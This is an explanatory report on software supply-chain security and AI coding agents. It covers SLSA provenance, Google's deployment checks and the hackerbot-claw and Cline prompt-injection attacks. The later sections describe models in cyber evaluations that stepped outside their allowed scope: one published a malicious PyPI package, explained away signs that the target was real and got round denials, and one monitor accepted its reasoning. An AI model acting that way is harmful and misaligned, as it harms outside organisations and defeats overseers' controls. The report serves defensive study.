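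Linsley lists what could have gone better, starting with the fact that TanStack did not monitor its own releases. Linsley also writes that once a project has set up trusted publishing, nobody reviews individual releases, and any code running in the workflow can obtain permission to publish.

An independent rebuilder would have built the same source on its own machines, without TanStack's cache, so the malicious material would not have reached it. People who install the rebuilder's copies rather than the project's would have been safe even if the build was not reproducible. If the build was reproducible, comparing the two packages would also have shown that the published one was wrong. But rebuilding and comparing take time, so they protect only people who wait for the result.

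### What the Source Track adds

Build provenance starts from a particular version of the source and doesn't record how that version came about. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 of the specification in November 2025, which includes a Source Track covering how source versions are produced. SLSA's *Source* defines the track's four levels.

| Source Level | What the project and its hosting service must do |
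|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system, which gives every version its own identifier |
| 2 | Preserve the full history, and issue signed evidence of who made each change, when, and under which controls |
| 3 | Continuously enforce the project's own rules, such as compulsory tests, on the branches it protects |
| 4 | Require two trusted people to agree to every change to those branches |

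The evidence at Level 2 and above is called source provenance. The hosting service has to create it at the time of the change, which makes it hard to fake a clean history later. Before installing a package, a user could require source provenance showing that the project followed its review rules and build provenance showing that the package came from the reviewed code.

Requiring both records would probably not have exposed the TanStack attack. The runs that published the malicious packages began when a maintainer merged two ordinary fixes, both of which could have had perfect source provenance. The attacker's code never became part of the main branch.

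Source provenance is also more reliable than the author name in a commit, which anyone can make up. TanStack's attacker used "claude" as the author name on the malicious commit, with an invented email address. This was not Anthropic's Claude, according to the postmortem. Under the Source Track, the hosting service should attribute a change to the account that logged in to submit it. If a coding agent works through a developer's login, the record gives the developer's name, so the agent needs its own account for the record to show which changes it made.

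### Whether a coding agent counts as a person

The Source Track defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Level 4 requires either that the author and the reviewer are two such people, or that two such people review the change. Read strictly, this means two people must review a change written by an agent. GitHub doesn't let the person who asked the Copilot agent for a change approve it. That rule guarantees a second person but not a second reviewer, so it meets this requirement only if the person who made the request counts as the author.

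The specification is strict because, according to its list of threats, someone who has a personal account and also controls a robot account can write a change with one and approve it with the other. It suggests barring robot accounts from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews when they do. Barring them is unrealistic for a company whose agents write most of its code, and extra reviews would take a lot of staff time.

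An organisation may also designate a "trusted robot" and permanently exempt it from a rule such as two-person review. The examples are Dependabot and programs that move code between repositories. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and a codebase that no one can influence alone.

That condition works for a conventional program, whose code largely determines what it does, but it fits a coding agent badly. Even if a company locks down the agent's harness and the choice of model, a stranger may still be able to steer the agent with text in a file it reads, as Liu warned. The agent would technically meet the definition even though one outsider influenced its behaviour. An organisation that wants to excuse an agent from review should therefore also ask who controls what the agent reads, which the definition leaves out.

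### A harmful change with accurate papers

Suppose a coding agent with its own account adds spreadsheet export to the invoicing library. The new code has a flaw that lets an outsider read customers' addresses. Two people review the change, miss the flaw and approve it. The tests pass, and the release workflow publishes version 2.6 from a Level 3 build service.

The source provenance lists the agent as the author and the two reviewers as approvers, and shows that the project enforced its rules. The build provenance identifies the approved version of the code, the usual builder and the usual workflow, and its hash matches the package. Everything in both records is true, so a shop that checks them before installing version 2.6 will still accept it.

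A higher SLSA level would not change this result. SLSA's list of threats includes a reviewer tricked into approving bad code, a reviewer who approves without looking, and two trusted people who conspire. The specification states that SLSA doesn't currently address any of the three. It suggests requiring more reviewers or more senior ones to make conspiracy harder, but warns of diminishing returns.

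The advice to compare a provenance record with its expected values also assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish to the registry but cannot write to the source repository. A coding agent with repository access may be unable to publish by itself, but its job is to change the source. The check can still expose, for example, a package built from another repository, but the agent doesn't need to build one because it can put its changes in the expected repository.

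The problem is slightly worse if the agent's approved change is to the release workflow itself. A checker that compares only the workflow's name and branch won't detect the change, because it alters only the instructions inside. Only a reviewer would have had the chance to object. This is a good reason to give the files that define a pipeline their own reviewers, as TanStack planned to do.

Once somebody discovered the flaw, the project could use the records to look up every version it had built since the agent's change, and every other change from the same account. Grafana's staff had to search thousands of pull requests for unauthorised work, and reliable records of who submitted each change would shorten that kind of search. Somebody would still have to read the agent's changes and decide which were harmful.

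Tracing the flaw into other people's software would be harder. A package's SLSA level applies to that package alone, not to its dependencies, so a shop's website could reach Build Level 3 with the flawed library inside it. Even at that level, the specification requires only a best effort to list the dependencies a build used. A separate Dependency Track was still in development when SLSA 1.2 came out. Until such lists are complete, some of the businesses running version 2.6 of the library will have no record of it.

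## Google's rule that only reviewed and verifiably built code may run

For more than a decade, Google has required a check on the provenance of software before it runs in its own data centres. The check, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), controls which programs may start on Borg, the system that runs Google's services across its machines. Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

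Google built Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) to guard against insiders. Google Cloud's May 2024 technical description, *Binary Authorization for Borg*, counts both employees who misuse their access and outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials as insider risks. BAB aims to stop anyone acting alone from reaching user data without proper authorisation, whether that person is malicious, has been hacked or has access by mistake. It is the closest established model for controlling a coding agent with repository access, because it works without anyone having to judge the agent's motives.

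### From a reviewed change to a running service

Most of Google's source code sits in one central repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. A build system then turns the code into a program and signs a provenance record for it. Employees can start builds but can't get inside the build system, which Google designed so that one build can't influence another. The program goes into a container image, which someone submits to Borg as a job, along with its settings.

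Every job runs under a service identity, an account that belongs to a service rather than a person. Borg gives the job cryptographic credentials for that identity, which the job must present to get data from another service. A program without these credentials can't reach the data, so Google runs its check just before issuing them.

The owners of each service write a policy for what may run under its identity. By default, the policy has three requirements:

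- Google can trace the program back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code comes from a specified place in the central repository.
- Any settings supplied at deployment have gone through the same review as code.

Changing the policy also requires a reviewed code change, so an agent could not loosen the rules alone.

Borg applies the policy even when the person or program submitting the job has permission to deploy, because someone with permission may make a mistake or intend harm. Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues call this principle "Verify Artifacts, Not Just People" in *Deploying Code*, a chapter of a Google book on security.

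The same chapter explains why a policy based on provenance is better than one based only on signatures. A company might want each service to run only code from its own repository. With signatures alone, the company would need a separate key for every repository and would have to trust the build system to choose the right one. Provenance lets the build system use one key for all repositories and record the repository's name, which the deployment check then compares with the service's policy.

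### A change that nobody has approved

Suppose the shop that uses the invoicing library has grown into a company with a rule like Google's. Its invoice service runs under an identity that can read customers' addresses. A coding agent writes a change that spells out the month on invoices, and the company's build system builds the new program from the agent's branch. A service account with permission to deploy then requests to run that program under the invoice service's identity.

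| Policy requirement | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company's build system made the program | Its signature is valid | Pass |
| The source is on the main branch, which accepts only approved changes | The source is on the agent's branch, with no approved review | Fail |
| The settings come from the reviewed repository | They match the reviewed version | Pass |

Because one requirement fails, the program doesn't start or receive any credentials, even though the service account has permission to deploy. A colleague then reads the change, notices that "September" no longer fits in its column and asks for a correction. Once the colleague approves and merges the corrected version, the build system rebuilds the program from the main branch, and this time it runs.

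In the meantime, the agent could have tested its branch under another identity that had access only to made-up customer data. Google similarly allows test and development jobs to run with fewer controls if they can't reach sensitive data.

Google's default policy checks where the code came from but doesn't check how carefully anyone read it. According to Google Cloud's description, being in the right place only "generally implies" a review. If the colleague had approved the change without opening it, the program would have passed.

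### Blocking, logging and emergencies

Google's deployment checks either block a program that breaks the rules or let it start and alert somebody. Google blocks violations when a job is submitted. It also checks running jobs at least once a day, because a policy may have changed since they started. It notifies the owners of any job that no longer complies, and they have to deal with it themselves.

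A few services have permission to skip the blocking, which leaves them with only the later check. That check runs daily, so it could easily come too late to stop anything as fast as the ChainDrop worm.

Google's experience also supports blocking. Lees and Chuvakin report that Google first ran Binary Authorization in audit-only mode, to avoid disrupting services, and found that its operations team was spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually move to enforcement after only a short trial to check that the rules are correct.

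Emergencies are the main exception. During an outage, engineers may need to run a repair that nobody has reviewed, or BAB may have failed and be blocking everything. A developer can then override the check but has to give a reason. BAB records the reason with a snapshot of the code and notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. The regular checks still look for jobs that started this way.

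Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might use the override to get around the rule, and they rely on logging and auditing to limit the danger. These safeguards are less reassuring against an AI agent, which can write a plausible reason in seconds and finish its work before anyone reads the notice. The obvious precaution is to let only people use the override. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, similarly recommends that a system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval and never leave that decision to the agent.

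### How the rule spread beyond Google

Google (2019) published a paper about BAB, and Google (2021) proposed SLSA, which it said BAB had inspired. By 2021, Google had used BAB for more than eight years and described it as mandatory for all production workloads. However, according to Google Cloud's description, every service on Borg must have a policy, but a service without sensitive data may have a lenient one or even turn BAB off.

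SLSA made BAB's main ideas, such as signed provenance from an isolated build, available to everyone. But a SLSA level doesn't by itself stop a program from running, so each organisation still needs its own check at deployment.

Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, free software that does roughly what Borg does for Google. Kubernetes has no built-in check of this kind, so it will run an image whether or not the company built or reviewed it, as Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ closing the supply chain gap in Kubernetes* explains. Block, a payments company, wrote an extension that verifies signatures and attestations before an image can start.

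Google also sells a version of its check for Kubernetes. According to Google Cloud's *Safeguard deploys*, customers can require proof that Google's build service made a container image, or that the image has no known vulnerabilities above a chosen severity. Shopify built a signing service called Voucher to work with Google's product. Shopify's build pipelines send each new image to Voucher, which runs security checks and signs the image according to the results.

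In each case, a company is describing its own systems. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many organisations check provenance at deployment, or how many block software that fails the check.

### Cost and delay

The most common practical objection is that the rule suits Google better than other organisations. When Google introduced BAB, most of its teams already shared one repository, one build system and one way of deploying software, and reviewed each other's code. Lees and Chuvakin call it "a huge challenge" to enforce the rules on teams that use different tools. They recommend that one central team control the route to production and provide templates for everyone else. Spradlin and colleagues concede that the more advanced controls, including provenance-based policies, may not make sense for a small organisation with little insider risk.

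That advice predates coding agents. A ten-person company may have had little reason to fear its own staff, but giving an agent repository access adds a new kind of insider. Lees and Chuvakin suggest adopting the rule in stages, first logging what it would have blocked, then requiring a signature from the company's own build system, and adding further checks later. The signature requirement alone stops anyone from deploying a program they built on a laptop, and commercial products already support it.

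Delay is a harder objection to answer, because every change to a sensitive service must wait for a reviewer. The emergency override helps only in a crisis, and separate test identities help only before release. If agents write code faster than people can review it, a company has to accept a queue, let AI models do some of the reviewing, or relax the policy. Other benefits partly make up for the delay. BAB automated many compliance checks that staff used to do by hand, and Google found its more uniform systems easier to debug.

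### What an approved program can still do

The rule works best against one version of the rogue deployment, a client program with privileged access to a company's model service. If that access required an identity with a strict policy, an unreviewed program could not get access.

The policy does less to stop an agent from spreading in other ways. Planted code that has passed review satisfies it. A program that legitimately reads a model's weights might also be able to send them to an outside machine, which need not enforce Google's rules.

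BAB checks which program runs and with what settings, but not what the program reads afterwards. An agent's approved harness might therefore follow instructions that a stranger hid in its input, and its build record would be the same as when it was doing its assigned task. The harness may also download new packages while it works, which guidance from ASD's ACSC lists as a risk because it exposes the system to untrusted code.

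In an example from that guidance, a company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Nobody altered the agent's code, so a check at deployment would have found nothing wrong.

Outside code is another weak point. When Google imports an open-source library, it checks that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version. But Google Cloud acknowledges that the company often lacks the same review controls for changes the library's own developers made. The latest version can itself contain malicious code, as XZ Utils did in March 2024, when its latest version had a backdoor.

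Google also makes an exception for the rapid, repeated experiments used to develop machine-learning code, which it says don't lend themselves to human review before every run. It uses "alternative controls" there but doesn't describe them. At an AI company, this is probably the most important exception, because coding agents do much of their work on such experiments.

### Separate identities and limited access for agents

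A deployment check can't supervise a running agent, so the agent's permissions have to limit the damage it can do. Official advice is recent and mostly voluntary. The joint guidance of May 2026 recommends giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and refusing access to any agent missing from a central register. Each agent should have only the access its task requires, through credentials that expire when the job ends. It should not be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs that record its actions.

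In a development system, this would mean giving a coding agent its own account instead of the developer's logins. An agent assigned to the invoicing library could propose changes to only that repository until it finished the task, but could not approve them, publish a release or deploy anything. A misled agent could still write bad code, but it would have no publishing token to misuse.

The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Companies where agents write most of the production code have gone well beyond that.

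Two proposals would apply BAB's idea of checking programs to agents. Under the joint guidance, agents would prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes tying each agent's short-lived identity to a signature covering its current code and model, and checking it at every critical operation. That would expose a swapped model or an altered harness, but not an unaltered agent that has read a malicious instruction.

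Formal standards for agent identity are still some way off. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in August 2026 that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system operating them. But its main document so far, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is a draft concept paper that consists mostly of questions. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

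NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents, addresses the running agent more directly. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) It advises companies to restrict agents to an approved list of network destinations, send that traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to shut agents down quickly. It recommends particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. It also tells companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so a policy with gaps in its implementation may not hold for long.

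## An AI agent that attacked GitHub Actions workflows

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public projects through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated workflows. Its profile contained the description "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and a request for cryptocurrency donations. The attacker's code ran in the workflows of at least four projects. However, a person probably chose the targets, and the worst damage may have started with an ordinary script rather than an AI agent.

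### Nine repositories in four days

A workflow can test a stranger's code fairly safely if it holds no secrets and can't change the project. hackerbot-claw looked for workflows that ran strangers' contributions with the project's own permissions, the same kind of weakness that TanStack's attacker used in May. The agent needed only a free GitHub account, which is less access than a coding agent usually has.

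GitHub later removed the account, but staff at Datadog, a monitoring company that was one of the targets, retrieved the account's activity log. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports 16 pull requests, two issues (public bug reports or requests) and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. Two analyses for security companies cover most of the same attacks: Varun Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026), for StepSecurity, and Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026), for Pillar Security. Eight of the targets are known by name.

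| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner | An attacker took over the repository with a stolen token |
| awesome-go, a list of software for the Go language | The attacker's code ran and sent out a token with write access |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | The attacker's code ran |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | The attacker's code ran and added a harmless change on a new branch |
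| A Microsoft AI project | Unclear whether the attacker's code ran |
| RustPython, a version of the Python language | Part of the attack ran, then failed |
| Ambient Code's platform | An AI reviewer refused the attacker's instructions |
| Datadog's main monitoring agent | An AI agent that sorts issues ignored the attacker's instructions |

Varun Sharma gives the number of compromised projects as four, five and six in different places. The number seems to depend on whether he counts Microsoft and RustPython, so four is the safest figure. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* repeats a claim that the bot scanned about 47,391 repositories. If that is right, the bot attacked roughly one in 5,000 of them.

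### What the agent did and what its operator chose

The evidence for which model the agent ran on is the account's own profile. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the attacker used OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent that can run on Claude.

Cohen most carefully examines how much the AI did alone. The account once pushed its first change 11 seconds after copying a project, and it ran some of its probes in 59-second cycles. This shows automation but not necessarily an AI model, because a script with prepared changes could work just as fast. The account's adaptation is better evidence of a model. It used different techniques to suit different projects, and at awesome-go it failed four times before succeeding on its fifth and sixth attempts, all within 18 hours.

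Other traces point to a person. Somebody started the account's own automation by hand ten times, in four sessions, during two regular periods of the day. The choice of prominent targets also suggests human judgement. Cohen concludes that the "autonomous agent" persona was partly a cover story: an operator selected the targets, chose which kinds of weakness to look for and made the strategic decisions, while the AI wrote the attack code, opened the pull requests and tried variations.

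That is probably the best reading, although it depends on timestamps and guesses about motives. Varun Sharma calls the bot autonomous but relies heavily on the bot's description of itself. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, also calls the campaign autonomous without giving evidence.

The campaign is still evidence of what AI agents can do. If the profile was accurate, Claude Opus 4.5 could do much of the practical work of breaking into a badly configured workflow, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. But nothing in the campaign copied itself, and nobody has shown that the agent had a goal of spreading.

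### Trivy's stolen token

Somebody used a stolen token to make Trivy's repository private, put an empty one in its place and delete 97 releases. They also published a malicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors. The extension gave any AI coding assistants on a developer's computer instructions to collect credentials and send them out. It is unknown how many people installed it.

The Trivy maintainers' audit logs suggest that the token was stolen before 28 February, when Varun Sharma and Cohen think hackerbot-claw stole it. Robert reproduces the maintainers' timeline in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*. Another account opened a pull request at 00:18 UTC on 27 February, and somebody was misusing the token by 12:01. hackerbot-claw opened its pull request about 15 hours after that. BoostSecurity recovered the other account's script and found that it used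 a well-known technique for stealing secrets. One of Trivy's maintainers thinks the same attacker probably controlled both accounts. If so, the operator may have obtained the campaign's most valuable token without using the AI agent.

Aqua Security replaced Trivy's credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March an attacker published a malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4, which stole credentials from the machines that ran it. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces this attack to the February theft and the incomplete clean-up. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later*, an early analysis, describes it as highly likely that the attacker used the same token.

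Ordinary automation then spread the malicious release, so the attacker didn't have to do anything further. Homebrew, a service that distributes programs to Mac and Linux computers, opened a pull request for the new version. The tests passed on six platforms, and Homebrew merged the update without human review about an hour and a half after opening the request.

Aqua Security found the name TeamPCP in the March malware but warned that the label could be false. TeamPCP was later linked to the release of the npm worm's source code. Stolen tokens can also pass from one attacker to another, so the people behind the March attack may not have been behind hackerbot-claw.

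### How the projects noticed

Datadog uses an AI system called BewAIre to look for malicious changes among the nearly 10,000 pull requests it receives each week. The first pull request from hackerbot-claw arrived at 05:26:25 UTC on 27 February. The attacker's code ran 17 seconds later but failed, and BewAIre raised an alert 16 seconds after that.

Eighteen minutes later a second pull request arrived, and this time the attack worked. The alert came much faster than a human reviewer would have responded, but the workflow ran even faster, and the alert didn't prevent the second attempt.

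Datadog's permission settings limited the damage. The workflow could write to the repository, but it could not change the main branch directly, approve a pull request or alter the labels that mark releases, and it had no access to critical secrets. These restrictions, an example of least privilege, worked before anyone knew who was behind the account. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt.

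Trivy had far less protection. Its stolen token worked across Aqua Security's public projects, and at least 33 workflows used it, according to BoostSecurity. BoostSecurity's scanner had flagged the weak workflow on 29 November 2025, three months before the theft. Robert discovered the damage on 1 March, when an update failed on a home computer and the repository turned out to be empty.

StepSecurity published its report that day, and Robinson's advisory is dated the same day. The advisory recommended read-only access by default, a maintainer's approval before workflows run on outsiders' contributions, and human review of every change to workflow files. These long-standing recommendations would have worked equally well against a human attacker.

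### When an agent takes text as an instruction

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that an AI agent will read. The agent follows them because it confuses them with its user's instructions, as Liu described. Outsiders have many chances to supply such text to build workflows, since anyone can usually open an issue or propose a change.

hackerbot-claw tried this on two projects that used Claude. At Ambient Code, it replaced the file of project instructions that the AI reviewer reads before starting work. The new text told the reviewer to alter a file, push the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, warned the maintainers and advised them not to merge. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again, presenting the instructions as ordinary project policy, and Claude refused again. That review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

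At Datadog, the attacker wrote two issues telling a Claude agent to abandon its job of assigning issues to teams. The agent recognised both as attacks and carried on with its work.

Ambient Code's reviewer had no permission to edit files or push changes, so it could not have carried out most of the instructions even if it had tried. Varun Sharma describes Claude's refusal as the only defence that held, which overlooks such limits on what the agents could do.

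Four refusals are also a small sample. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker who gets 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of deceiving Claude Opus 4.6 at least once. If the attempts were independent, about one in 400 would succeed. Opening an issue is free, so a patient attacker could easily make hundreds of attempts. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the figure for 100 attempts was 40.7%.

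### The Cline case

An agent at Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, was easier to deceive. In December 2025 the maintainers added a Claude agent to sort new issues, gave it broad permissions and let any GitHub user trigger it. Khan found in *Clinejection* that instructions in an issue's title could make the agent run an outsider's code, which could eventually expose the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions every time.

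Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, tried several times to reach Cline and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day. It also tried to revoke the exposed publishing token but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token, which still worked, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the correct token.

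Khan could not prove that the intruder got in by deceiving the agent, though that was the most obvious route. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the intruder had found Khan's test before publication and used prompt injection against Cline's real workflow.

The unauthorised version's only change was to install OpenClaw, the same agent that hackerbot-claw reportedly used. Cline maintains that the release delivered no malicious code because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release as malicious. The Hacker News quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who considered the impact low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service.

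In this case, an agent's harness reached users' machines through a normal registry without their consent. The harness came without model weights and was delivered using a stolen token, so the case shows that the delivery route works but not that an agent would choose to use it.

Cline removed the AI workflow and stopped its publishing workflows from using the shared cache. Khan also recommended giving any future issue-sorting agent only the tools it needs, and using separate credentials for test releases, because Cline's test credentials could publish real ones. Plate advised adopting trusted publishing and switching off the older tokens, since a forgotten token can bypass the new system.

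### Directed, deceived or acting on its own aim

An attacker can give an agent a harmful task, as hackerbot-claw's operator apparently did. The model may refuse, but the attacker can describe the work as security research or switch to a model that refuses less often. Stopping the operator or closing the accounts the agent depends on should end the attack.

Cline gave its issue-sorting agent a harmless job, but an outsider's text tricked the agent into doing something else. Cline can fix this by restricting what the agent reads and what it can do afterwards.

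An agent acting on its own aim would pursue something that neither its user nor an attacker had asked for, such as keeping a copy of itself running. The "Keep Me Running" section of hackerbot-claw's profile, which listed addresses for donations, is very weak evidence of such an aim. The operator could have written it, and nobody had sent any money when Cohen checked.

Some cases fall between these categories. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Adamya Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian who asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book months further ahead than the system allowed, and it removed another person from a waiting list. Nobody had told it to do either, and no attacker had deceived it. It chose these methods itself while still trying to get its user into the class. A coding agent could do similar harm in a build pipeline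 if it treated a security check as an obstacle to its task.

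## Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package on PyPI

In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python registry, while working on a supposedly fictional exercise. Nobody had asked it to attack anyone outside the exercise, whereas a person probably picked the targets in the attacks on GitHub workflows. Anthropic learned what the model had done only by going back through its records.

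### Six runs out of 141,006

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six runs, grouped into three incidents, a model had gained access to real organisations' systems.

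All six took place in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, but the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The models had been through their usual safety training, but they ran without the filters that normally block hacking because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

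Anthropic found the three incidents within a day of starting the review. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August among some overlooked runs while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, and found nothing else as serious.

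| Model | Runs | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package and used stolen credentials to enter a company's database | Explained them away |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Accepted that the company was real and carried on |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's systems after its own target shut down | Explained them away for a long time, then stopped |
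| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's details | Hardly considered them |

The Opus 4.6 run is the least worrying of the four in one respect. The model accidentally made its task impossible and then tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness kept the session going.

### Less than an hour on PyPI

Mythos 5's exercise was to hack a fictional company. A document in the scenario suggested that someone there regularly installed software from PyPI, so the model decided to upload a malicious package there and wait. Anthropic thinks the exercise's designers may have intended this kind of solution, though presumably not on the real PyPI.

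The model had no PyPI account, and the registry's sign-up requirements delayed it for more than 1,300 actions. At one point it looked for money to pay for something it needed to register. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. Mythos 5 continued until it had an account, then published three versions of the package.

Fifteen real systems installed the package and ran its code. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. Automatic scanners like this one are one of the main defences against the npm worms.

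PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. According to Anthropic, the registry's security systems did this automatically, but a headline in the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* credits someone from Vienna with stopping the software. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a newsletter by the journalist who wrote that story, links to it. Both accounts could be true if an outside report triggered the automatic removal. The newsletter also describes how an outsider called Boyd identified the package, apparently within weeks of Anthropic's disclosure, which had not named it.

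The removal does not seem to have led anyone to Anthropic. The session continued, and the model was preparing another malicious package when time ran out.

### Anthropic's second reading

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which the model itself doesn't act as its developers intend. The models had been told in the prompt that there was no internet, so they could "arguably reasonably" take whatever they found to be part of the simulation. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

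Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) weakens both claims. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment it recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its backing off in the original run may have been luck. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

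The September assessment identifies two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and a reckless model is willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The clearest evidence of bias comes from comparing Mythos 5's reasoning during the run with the judgments of separate instances of the same model. Anthropic showed those instances the tool results from the run, one at a time and without any context, and they judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1% of them. The model could recognise the real internet, but rarely did once its plan depended on the internet being fake. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then decided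 that the registry must be simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of staging.

Anthropic also tested whether a more accurate belief would have changed what the model did. Researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing and added signs that the internet was real. With those signs, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without them. The model stopped using that route only when it was told outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, and even then it searched for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

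A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but not for long. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on written instructions to keep a coding agent within bounds, because long coding tasks can run to hundreds of turns.

Anthropic could not find a single cause for the bias. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises about respecting boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The company released the other version, which its staff found more usable, and now considers it a mistake to have left those exercises out. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of them showed markedly less biased reasoning.

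### The 82% figure

Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope to see how common this behaviour was. An AI auditor ran the scenario and simulated the internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a backdoored package, faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 12%.

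The 82% figure comes from new scenarios, not repeats of the PyPI run, so it isn't the chance that Mythos 5 would do the same thing again. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rate. In every harmful run the model treated at least part of its surroundings as fake, and this time it was right. No one knows how often a model faces an impossible task in ordinary work. Mythos 5 did far worse than the other models, and that comparison is more informative than the absolute figure.

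A second set of simulations more closely resembles the everyday work of coding agents. The tasks came from software engineering, data engineering and system operations, and the model could not finish them without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Sonnet 4.6, an older model, in 70%, and Opus 5 in 15%. Mythos 5.1 never did. The recklessness therefore also occurs outside hacking exercises, but in this test it had largely disappeared from the newest model.

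### A monitor that the model persuaded

Anthropic also checked whether safeguards it uses elsewhere would have caught the first three incidents. The cybersecurity filters on its released models would have blocked all three almost immediately. New live monitors, built over the summer to stop sandbox escapes, also reliably detected the behaviour.

Two broader tools did less well. Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, checks each action before the agent takes it. The offline monitor is an AI model that reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage.

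| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably a miss |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model mentioned the harm |

The offline monitor missed the most serious case, probably because it read Mythos 5's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic showed it the instructions, actions and results without the reasoning. Developers often read a model's reasoning to try to catch bad intentions early. Here the reasoning made the monitor less effective, though there is no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to fool it.

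Auto mode would have denied most of Mythos 5's actions, but the model often responded to a denial by trying something similar. In a limited number of tests, its workarounds were simple and auto mode denied most of them too, so Anthropic thinks auto mode would broadly have stopped the model.

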